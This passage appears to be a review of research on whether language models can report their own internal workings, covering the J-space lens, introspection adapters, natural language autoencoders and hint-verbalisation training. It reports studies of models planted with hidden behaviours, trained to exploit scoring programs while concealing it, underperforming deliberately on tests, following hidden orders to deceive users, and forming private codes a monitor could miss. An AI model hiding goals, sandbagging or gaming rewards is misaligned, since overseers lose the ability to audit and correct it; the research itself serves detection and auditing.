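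The most important tests concern steps that the model uses but never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The lens lists "spider" in the network's intermediate layers, and replacing "spider" with "ant" there changes the answer to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

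Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the network seems to use "spider" before it has found the number of legs. This timing is evidence against another explanation, that the spider direction contained a trace of "eight" and the swap changed the answer directly.

The same state can also serve several purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes replacing the internal state for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to match. If the network had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, a single edit should have changed at most one answer.

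In a larger set of swaps, 42 of 48 worked for countries, but none of 48 worked for number words at the same strength. Either the network handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them does not match the words for them. In either case, the results about spiders and countries may not extend to arithmetic.

### The same information, reportable or not

The J-space could explain why a model uses some information that it doesn't report, because the same information can be inside or outside the J-space depending on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model short passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue a passage, the model has to track the number of characters in a line so it can break the next line in the right place. It did this well, but the lens listed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the J-space,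 and in one case the model answered "46".

They then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The model now reported a length of 65 but still broke lines in the same place. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from F, for forty-six, to S. The model had the count throughout, but put it into the J-space only when it had to report the count or do something unusual with it.

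A second experiment shows that a state can be in the J-space without driving the behaviour. When the model was given a Spanish passage, the lens listed "Spanish" whatever the task. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. So even a report drawn from a real internal state can be unfaithful. If a model says it wrote Spanish because it recognised the language, the state behind that report may not be the one that guided the writing.

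The researchers also blocked the J-space more generally by removing its ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero under the strongest blocking, and it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

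Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that a model can still do without the J-space "automatic" and tasks it does worse without the J-space "flexible". But they also suggest defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass it. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, so the explanation works best for tasks that someone has already examined with the lens.

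The table-lookup models would be a good test case for the lens. If the workspace explanation is right, the difference between the two numbers should be missing from their J-space, or present but unavailable when the models explain themselves. If the difference and the word "subtract" were both in the J-space during the explanation, and the models still described another rule, the workspace explanation would fail for this case. The researchers have released their code, and the lens also runs on open models. But they studied mainly large commercial models and do not know whether smaller ones have as rich a J-space.

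### Does a procedure ever appear there?

Some of the J-space's contents come close to describing a procedure. For (4+17)×2+7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. The lens can also show the name of an operation, as when the model had to give the Chinese antonym of "small" and the lens's list included "opposite".

In another experiment, the model saw a series of choices between A and B and learned whether the last one had made it happy or sad. The lens listed words such as "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second. Exchanging these words in the J-space reversed the model's next choice, so the strategy they named governed its behaviour.

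But naming a procedure doesn't always describe its steps. "Switch" fully describes a strategy with two options, while "arithmetic" explains almost nothing about how a network adds. To describe a procedure, a model also needs to know which inputs went into which operation and in what order. The lens cannot show this because it produces a list of separate words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. They suspect that the J-space has more structure than their tool can detect.

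An experimental extension, the "oracle lens", produces short phrases. On a piece of faulty code, it gave "delete keys while iterating", which names an action and when it happens. This phrase is more informative than a list of words, but it describes the code the model was reading rather than how the model found the fault.

Intermediate results and the names of operations enter the J-space, but the procedure that connects them probably does not. This explanation best fits the findings, but it is an inference because the experiments looked for concepts, not procedures. The connections between the network's parts carry out the procedure, and the network doesn't need to represent those connections as well. A model asked how it got 49 might find 21 and 42 in its earlier activations and work out what it must have done. Ericsson and Simon similarly proposed that people can report what they were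 attending to but have to infer the rest.

The inference would also explain why addition is hard to report. There may be no single word for Haiku's "sum near 92" feature or its "sum ends in 5" feature. Even if both entered the J-space, a model would still have to represent how they combine. Researchers could refute this explanation by finding a state that represents the combination and showing that changing it alters the model's description of its method but not the sum.

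### What outside researchers make of it

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) compares the J-space with the human "global workspace", a concept from a theory the two helped develop. In this theory, the brain's specialised systems work mostly in isolation, and people can report only what enters a shared channel all these systems can read. Dehaene and Naccache, like Gurnee and colleagues, also discuss whether this bears on machine consciousness, but what a model can report does not depend on the answer.

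Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark and regard the line-length experiment as a neat demonstration of information becoming accessible on demand. They note that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often make up explanations for the rest. They suggest the J-space has a similar limit, citing the addition case, but say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

Two of their criticisms are relevant to reporting. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace or does not. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the blend, but from about a third of the way through the layers, the network usually settled on one country or the other.

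The other criticism is that 25 active concepts seems too many when people can hold only three or four items in mind. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were different words for the same idea. Later tests supported this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. If so few unrelated ideas can be present at once, a method that depends on hundreds of small rules acting together, as some researchers describe arithmetic, is unlikely to appear among them in full.

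This commentary is outside criticism but not a replication. Anthropic invited it, and the commentators exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers while the work was still changing. Earlier work by other teams, which Gurnee and colleagues review, supports parts of the account. Wendler and colleagues used an older lens to find English-like intermediate states in models working in other languages, and Janiak and colleagues found that middle layers switch sharply between interpretations when the input changes gradually. Neither result by itself shows that models use the same set of states for both silent reasoning and report.

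### Training what a model would say

If reasoning and reporting share the same states, changing what a model would say about a situation should also change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 by stopping the model partway through tasks, asking it to reflect, and training it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. They trained only these reflections, not the model's behaviour on the tasks.

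In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug, without being asked to reflect. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers blocked the ethical words that training had added to the J-space, the score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on those words.

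The result was less clear in a second test, where the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and blocking raised it to 0.23. But blocking also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on the blocked words.

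These results count against a strict version of separate learning, because training on words alone changed the model's behaviour through states that it also uses for speech. They do not show that the model's reflections accurately described how it works. The training taught the model which principles to mention, and its behaviour moved closer to those principles.

### Traits of a character

A commenter offered the third explanation as a rough intuition in a forum discussion of the table-lookup experiment, which did not test it. Developers train a model to write as a particular character, the helpful assistant. According to this conjecture, a model can learn a new rule either as a trait of this character or only as a pattern that links inputs to outputs. It could report a trait because the trait is part of how it represents the character. If it learned only the pattern, it would give the right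 answers but could not report the rule, because the rule would not be part of that representation.

Whether a model represents a trained behaviour as part of its character would depend on what it has already learned about people. Many people like risky bets, so a model that learns to choose them can easily represent its character as a risk-taker. But hardly anyone would look at an unfamiliar puzzle with Greek letters and colours and know at once to subtract, so a model trained on that puzzle has no familiar kind of person to represent itself as.

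If the conjecture is right, models will find a rule easier to report when it fits a recognisable character. Researchers could test this by training one model to choose the cheaper option in every purchase, and another to choose the option whose name has more letters. Both rules involve a single comparison. If the models learned their rules equally well but only the first could report its rule, even after allowing for guesses, that would support the conjecture. Equally accurate reports from both models would count against it.

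Some existing evidence fits this explanation. A fixed vector that made models prefer risk also made them report that preference. Gurnee and colleagues found that the training that turns a model into an assistant also changes its J-space. When a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the trained assistant's J-space contained "dangerous" while it was still reading the message. At the same point, the J-space of the model before that training contained words such as "pain" and "feels", which describe the user's situation rather than the assistant's reaction.

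They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to please flawed scoring programs and to hide this aim. At the start of its replies, its J-space contained "reward" and "bias" alongside words for itself such as "assistant", even when the question was 17 times 23. These words seem to describe a standing trait of the model, but they may instead reflect the beliefs it was taught about those scoring programs.

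The random preference weights are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. No familiar kind of person values ceiling height at −37 and floor area at 62, yet GPT-4o could partly report such weights. GPT-3.5 could also define many of the arithmetic functions it had learned under meaningless names. Names might explain both results, since each set of weights belonged to a named character and each function had a name to attach the knowledge to. But that would be a different explanation from the conjecture, because having a name would matter more than being a trait of the assistant.

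The conjecture is compatible with the J-space account. Perhaps learning a trait changes states in the J-space, while learning a bare pattern changes connections outside it. Applying the lens to the thrift model and the letter-counting model would test this too.

### Reasoning that training leaves behind

If a model can learn a rule as a simple pattern, it may keep writing out reasoning it no longer needs. The online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls this "vestigial" reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function through evolution. It argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanied a reward, whether or not it helped earn the reward.

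The mathematics makes this plain. Suppose a model receives input $x$, writes reasoning $c$ and gives answer $a$, and the reward $R$ depends only on the answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update is proportional to

$$R(a)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(c\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a\mid x,c)\big].$$

The same reward multiplies both terms, so rewarding an answer makes all the reasoning before it more likely, including sentences that had no effect on the answer. Over many examples, useless sentences that appear equally often with right and wrong answers become neither more nor less likely on average.

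The essay's main example is the model that learned to approve loans for Canadians and reject Americans. At the author's request, one of the researchers behind that experiment tested the trained model without letting it reason before giving its recommendation. The model had followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that did not ask for reasoning. The author concludes that the reasoning is mostly unnecessary and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

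That overstates the support for the hypothesis. If half the applicants were Canadian, guessing would score 50%, and the model without its reasoning would have kept only between half and two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The model can often apply the rule without written reasoning, but it largely follows that reasoning when there is some, as the earlier test with switched nationalities showed. The written reasoning and the model's internal computation seem to partly duplicate each other.

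The account does better at explaining why training sometimes makes a model mention the deciding factor more often and sometimes less. If the rule is to approve applicants whose income exceeds their expenses, a model that mentions this surplus will usually reach the rewarded answer, so training encourages the mention. If the rule is to approve applicants whose expenses exceed their income, mentioning how the two compare will usually lead to the wrong answer. The model is rewarded more often when it calls the deficit small or praises the applicant's degree, so training reinforces those statements instead. Across the rules in the loan experiment, training tended to increase mentions of the factor when they were initially correlated with the rewarded answer and reduce them when they were correlated with the wrong one.

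A reader of *Vestigial reasoning in RL* objected that leftover reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalised length. The author agrees that it probably would, but expects the loan model to then write no reasoning, because it can apply the rule without writing it out. A penalty might also push models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. In either case, the reasoning would not explain the rule any better.

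The same explanation fits gpt-oss-20b, which learned to play the board game well while still saying that it did not know the rules. The reward depended on its moves, and saying "I know the rules" would not have improved them, so nothing in the training pushed the model to change that statement.

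## Training models to explain their own workings

Developers could train a model directly on questions about its own workings, but they would need correct answers to compare the model's answers with, and nobody has those for most of these questions. People could rate the explanations instead, but then training would reward whatever sounded right to the raters. For example, raters who learned column addition at school would likely accept Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1, even though it adds numbers differently.

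In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this difficulty with a thought experiment. A model guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners can see into the vault only through a camera. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the model might represent this internally while the owners noticed nothing. The owners therefore train a *reporter*, an added part of the model, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are confident of the answer.

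Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts into words what the model itself represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what the owners would believe after looking at the camera picture, and reports that. Their reports differ only when the picture fools the owners, which is when the owners most need the report.

Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. Suppose the owners label 1,000 cases and a picture fools them in 20. The direct translator will match 98% of their labels and the human simulator 100%, so training will favour the simulator. If every label were right, both would match all of them, and the result would depend on which reporter is easier for the network to learn. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, and for each they described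 a case where it could fail.

Researchers have therefore looked for answers that do not depend on what a person finds believable. Usually they run an experiment on the model and use the result as the correct answer.

### Answers from inside the network

Li and colleagues took their answers from tools researchers use to study a network's internals. They trained a copy of the target model to explain the target, which they left unchanged. For comparison, they also trained other models to explain the same target.

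One task was to describe a feature. An automated tool had already summarised the passages that activate each feature, for example as "city names". The researchers put the feature's list of numbers into the explainer in place of a word and trained it to write the summary. They then tested it on new features and on complete activations, which were not in its training data. The scores below are correlations, multiplied by 100, between the activity predicted from a description and the actual activity.

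| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its input with the target | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Summary of the most similar training feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 |

The copy did best overall, although one of its rivals was nine times as large. The larger model did worse partly because different networks represent the same concept by different lists of numbers, so an outsider first has to learn to convert between them. It improved a great deal once the researchers taught it a conversion. Li and colleagues treat the copy's matching format as a source of privileged access, but an outsider might overcome this advantage with a better conversion.

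A second task was to predict the result of an intervention. For example, a researcher can run a model on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome for itself in 64.0% of cases, up from 5.0%. Llama, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 54.1%. When the researchers withheld the inserted activation and gave Qwen only the text and the location, it still scored 59.9%. Most of its success therefore did not depend on reading the activation, though as a copy of the target model, Qwen may also be able to predict the outcome by running much the same computation itself.

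The third task was to say whether and how a model's answer would change without a hint. Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, with 33.1% exact answers against 18.2%, so Llama had no advantage by the usual comparison with an outsider. Li and colleagues still see a sign of privileged access, because each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. A difference in difficulty between the two targets could not produce that pattern, because both explainers would then have done better on the same target.

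An explainer trained in this way is also limited by the tools used to train it. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions with the lowest score and attributed only 27% of them to real failures by the explainer. Most of the other low scores came from faulty reference summaries, inconsistent scoring or features that were rarely active. Researchers can correct a wrong label for a "city names" feature, but it is less clear how they could train a model to report a step that their tools have never found.

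### Answers from rerunning the model

Researchers can find out how a hint influences a model's answer without looking inside the network, by running the model with and without the hint. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, then trained the model to answer questions of the form "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?"

This training has a complication. It changes the model's weights, so it may also change how the model responds to hints, and the answers collected beforehand then describe a model that no longer exists. To limit this, Guo and colleagues trained on two things at once, minimising

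$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the recorded explanation $e$ to a question $q$ about itself. The second penalises it for moving away from the original model's answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

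The penalty reduced the change in behaviour but did not eliminate it. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The training data would then contain "my answer would change to B", but the true statement about the trained model would be "my answer would not change". On held-out questions where the two statements differed and the trained model's explanation matched one of them, it usually described the trained model's current behaviour rather than the original model's. The rate was 79% for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request.

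A plausible reason is that the training answers stayed mostly true of the model throughout training. A network can fit such data by learning what the earlier model did, or by reusing the computation that produces its own answers. If reuse is easier to learn, the model will describe its current self wherever it differs from the earlier model. On this explanation, the direct translator from the vault example was the easier reporter to learn.

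Guo and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one question to another and measuring how far each copy moved the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89. The correlation was only 0.527 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations matched the original model better than they matched the trained one. They also controlled the accuracy of the training answers by generating new ones at every step and making a fixed share wrong. The model learned to explain itself when at least 70% of the answers were right. At 60% or below, its explanations matched neither its old nor its new behaviour.

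Even when Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, the resulting model described itself better than it described Llama. Its accuracy was lower, however, at 69% compared with 88% when trained on Qwen's own explanations.

In another test, researchers taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions but trained it to explain itself only on ordinary questions. The model then correctly described how a hint affected its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. A model that had not learned those answers could predict them only at chance, so the first model's explanations reflected its newly learned behaviour.

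These are the clearest signs that training can produce more than imitation, but the task is narrow. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, and the questions named that cue, so the model only had to say whether it mattered and never had to find it. They also regard their explanation, which is based on the accuracy of the training answers, as incomplete because runs with different learning rates produced evidence against it.

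### Writing the influence into the reasoning

A model can also learn to mention an influence while it reasons. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their method "verbalization fine-tuning". They gave Llama 3.1 8B hints that pointed to wrong answers and collected cases in which it followed a hint without saying so. For each case, they took the reasoning Llama had written without the hint and had Claude edit it to say that the hint was drawing the model towards the suggested option, and to end by choosing that option. They then fine-tuned Llama on the edited texts.

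The real test came afterwards. Turpin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the wrong answers that the hints suggested. They used seven kinds of hint, five of which had not appeared in the fine-tuning. For comparison, they gave one model no preparation and trained another to ignore hints. Averaged over the five new kinds, the results were:

| Preparation | Admission rate before reinforcement learning | Admission rate after | Share of all answers that followed a hint silently, after |
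|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to mention hints | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column is the rate at which hints influenced the answers, multiplied by the share of those cases in which the model didn't admit it. All three models learned to follow the hints at least 99% of the time, so their scores differ almost entirely because of how often they admitted it. Training a model to ignore hints backfired, because it still learned to follow them from the later reward and had meanwhile almost stopped mentioning them.

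The rise from 43% to 94% fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning makes a model write more often what it already writes sometimes, in this case sentences about the hint.

Claude wrote the admissions, and the model learned to follow the hint openly in its reasoning. It probably did not learn to observe a hidden influence. The admission can be faithful because it helps produce the answer. That is useful for anyone reading the reasoning, but the method works only if the model can carry out the shortcut in words. All seven cues were features of the prompt that marked one option in a multiple-choice question. The loan officer's rule about nationality would be a harder case, because no one had given that model a sentence such as "the applicant is Canadian, so I approve" to build on.

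### Models with planted behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted whole behaviours in hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so they knew what peculiarity each version should report. One mentions tidal pools in any context, one introduces new errors when asked to fix spelling, and one always buys the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these versions, made it describe its own peculiarity. A further round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

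The same adapter has to produce a different description in each version, so it cannot succeed by memorising one answer. The important test is on models that someone else trained for another purpose. AuditBench is a collection of 56 such models, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour among them, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. Its makers had trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right for 59% of the models, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the network's internals.

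The reports describe what a model does but rarely how or why. Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, the models reported complying with harmful requests, and a summary of the reports identified this behaviour 57.8% of the time, but none of the reports mentioned the cipher.

They also tried the adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of scoring programs. The model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted habits with the adapter and two without it. But the answers never included the aim that connected the habits, which was to get high scores. An observer would learn more from the aim than from a list of habits, because the aim also predicts what the model will do when it learns of a new bias.

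False alarms are common too. Two models were built to underperform deliberately on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of their replies attributed this behavior to the model giving the reply, but so did 15.8% of replies from other misaligned models. If one model in ten underperformed deliberately, a single such reply would raise the probability that the model giving it does so from 10% to only about 19%.

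In the Qwen3 family, larger models gained more from an adapter. With it, models correctly reported new planted behaviours 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. The adapter was weaker on behaviours that the starting model already had, which include the habits a model picks up in ordinary training. For two such behaviours, the rate of correct reports was 8% to 10%, compared with 22% to 26% when researchers added the same behaviours later.

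### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers know what to look for when they have given a model a hint or planted a behaviour in it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts (2026) trained models to mention such hints in their chains of thought, and found much weaker results in more general settings. An informal study from the same year set out to build training data from behaviour that nobody had planned.

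The researchers ran models on thousands of real user prompts and had an AI agent pick out surprising replies. The agent then kept editing each prompt until it found what caused the reply. In one case, a model kept misreading the range of a simple function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake almost disappeared.

These investigations led to two kinds of training. The first trained the model to predict whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. This worked, and the skill carried over to hints, which the training data had not targeted. The second trained the model to explain its behaviour in its own words and propose experiments to check the explanation. This is closer to what a user wants, but the improvement carried over to hints in only one model, which has 397 billion parameters. Its score on hints rose from 0.59 to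 0.68.

The study found no sign of privileged access. Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and both did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that only read the same transcripts. A model can evidently get better at such predictions by learning what tends to influence models like itself.

This conflicts with the advantage Li and colleagues found for the same pair of models on hints, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Guo and colleagues also found that a model had an advantage in explaining itself. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the model that had already learned to explain itself. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, while the model explaining itself was right about 88% of the time. But their comparison covered only small changes in behaviour on one kind of question. For the wider range of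 behaviour that users meet, the evidence so far favours the view that models explain themselves by guessing well.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Every method so far needs a set of known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code, which in their version is a passage of English.

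The system uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives one activation $h$ and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces a new activation $\hat h$. Training adjusts both to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$. With $\bar h$ for the average activation, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

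which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one.

This score does not require the text to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led to each activation. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbaliser close to its earlier style. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the score rose.

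#### Editing the description

The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them and checking whether the original model's behaviour changed to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line included a prediction that the next line would probably end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from both the original and the edited text. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the method succeeded only about half the time.

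The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit may just have made the model more likely to say it. A second test avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the activation at the end of that line. This edit did not specify which number to say, but the resulting change to the activation led the model to give odd numbers more often than a random change did.

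The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more reliable. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

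### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) base their objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* on the fact that a description can improve as a code while remaining partly false. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a phone number identifies a household without describing who lives there. It does not show that the text correctly says what the activation represents or does.

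In early work, Slava Chalnev independently developed the same kind of autoencoder. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations, so the descriptions had lost some of the information in the activations.

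The verbaliser and the reconstructor can also develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports an experiment in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. In pairs trained together, the verbaliser consistently came to use false wording that the reconstructor relied on. If a verbaliser mentioned a king whenever a passage was about tax records, for instance, the reconstructor could learn this pattern and rebuild the right activation from a false sentence.

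Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing their order and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But this test would not detect a code made of false statements, because those statements keep their meaning when they are paraphrased, reordered or translated.

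The descriptions may be believable because of the starting summaries rather than the reconstruction score. In another informal experiment from 2026, researchers started some autoencoders with plausible descriptions and others with implausible ones. During training, the first group's measured plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6%, while the second group's rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

Šekrst and Geld also give a weaker reading of the interventions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, they added the content of that edit to the network. The model may have reacted much as it would to a new instruction saying that even numbers carry a penalty. This would show that the added state can affect the choice, but it leaves open whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a memory of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers. A useful control would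 be to make the same edit to a false statement in the description. If that changed the model's behaviour just as much, a successful edit would be little evidence that the original statement was true.

#### Does the text say anything that the input does not?

A verbaliser might also produce a good description by inferring what text the target model had been given. In 2025, researchers examining earlier methods of this kind found that a system with no access to the target's internals could do well on the usual benchmarks. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge rather than the target's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on most of their quantitative tests too.

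Their best reply is an experiment with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in scoring programs and to hide that it did so. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, the descriptions sometimes identified this as a known bias of such programs, which nothing in the recipe request would suggest. An AI investigator with the autoencoder could work out the aim behind the model's habits without seeing its training data. The introspection adapter had failed to reveal that aim in the Llama-based copy of the experiment that Shenoy and colleagues used.

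But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so its explanation could have come from what that model had already learned about scoring programs rather than from the activation. One result suggests that the activation did matter. Autoencoders trained on a later layer, which also started from the same model, mentioned particular biases but not the scoring programs. Either source may be good enough for someone investigating a model, since the information is correct, but someone who wants to know what the network was computing when it wrote the recipe needs to know which source the explanation came from.

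### Searching for a prompt that states the rule

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* leaves a model's weights unchanged and uses a program to search for instructions that make the model score well. If the model needs a rule to succeed, the search has to find words that convey it. In ordinary training, the rule ends up in the weights, where nobody can read it.

In the table-lookup task, such a program might try "add the two numbers", get wrong answers, and eventually arrive at "take the smaller number from the larger". With the invented loan applications, it might arrive at "approve Canadians and reject Americans". A reader would immediately see the shortcut, whereas the model trained by reinforcement learning never mentioned it. Anyone can check whether the instruction matters by deleting it and measuring the score again. The method also doesn't require a set of correct explanations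 to start from.

However, the instruction describes one rule that works for the task, and a model trained in the usual way may have learned a different one. If the loan data fit both a rule about nationality and a rule about a correlated detail, the search could find one rule while the trained model learned the other. The score also does not require clear instructions, so a prompt full of examples or an odd phrase that happens to work could score as well as a plain statement of the rule. Some skills, such as playing good chess without writing out any reasoning, may need weight changes that no instruction can replace.

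Even a correct instruction gives only the operational principle. "Take the smaller number from the larger" would not tell anyone how the network subtracts.

### Has any method recovered a procedure?

No published result shows any of these methods recovering a multi-step algorithm, such as the two chains Haiku uses for addition. Guo and colleagues trained models to report the effect of one factor, and Turpin and colleagues trained them to admit that one factor had influenced them. Shenoy and colleagues obtained descriptions of behaviour. A successful prompt search would yield a rule for the task, possibly one with several steps, but those might not be the steps the network uses.

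The interventions that Li and colleagues used come closer. If a model could say what would happen after each of many changes to its activations, a researcher could combine the answers into a diagram of the computation. But each question covered one position in the text and a quarter of the network's layers at once. Qwen's answers about itself were exactly right 64% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would get five in a row right only about 11% of the time.

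The autoencoders produced the closest thing to an account of a procedure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoders' descriptions at different points in the text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on this stored answer. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question and later prevailed over one for numbers ending in 92.

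This account gives the order of events, and a separate method confirmed it. The researchers had to assemble it themselves, though, from descriptions of single activations, all from one layer. It explains why the model reported 491 instead of 492, but not how the network did the sum.

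## Why it matters for safety which rule a model runs on

Most people don't need to know how a network did a sum, because they can check the result. The method matters more when mistakes are expensive and nobody can check each answer in time. For such cases, the argument for finding out which rule a model follows is:

1. Before people rely on a model, its developers can test it in only a few of the situations it will meet.
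2. Different rules can give the same answers on every test and different answers elsewhere.
3. The rule a model states may not be the one it follows.
4. So neither good test results nor a convincing explanation is enough to predict what the model will do where mistakes are costly.

The argument applies equally to a model that repeats a doctor's guess and to one that behaves well only while someone is watching.

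### How much a test can show

The philosophers Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that a system usually has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Even a form with 40 yes-or-no questions can be answered in more than a trillion ways.

Testers can estimate how often a model fails without trying every input. If they draw 10,000 cases at random from those the model will handle, and it passes them all, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. That is good enough for many uses. But a model that makes a million decisions a day could still fail up to about 300 times a day, and those failures may include the cases where failure does the most harm.

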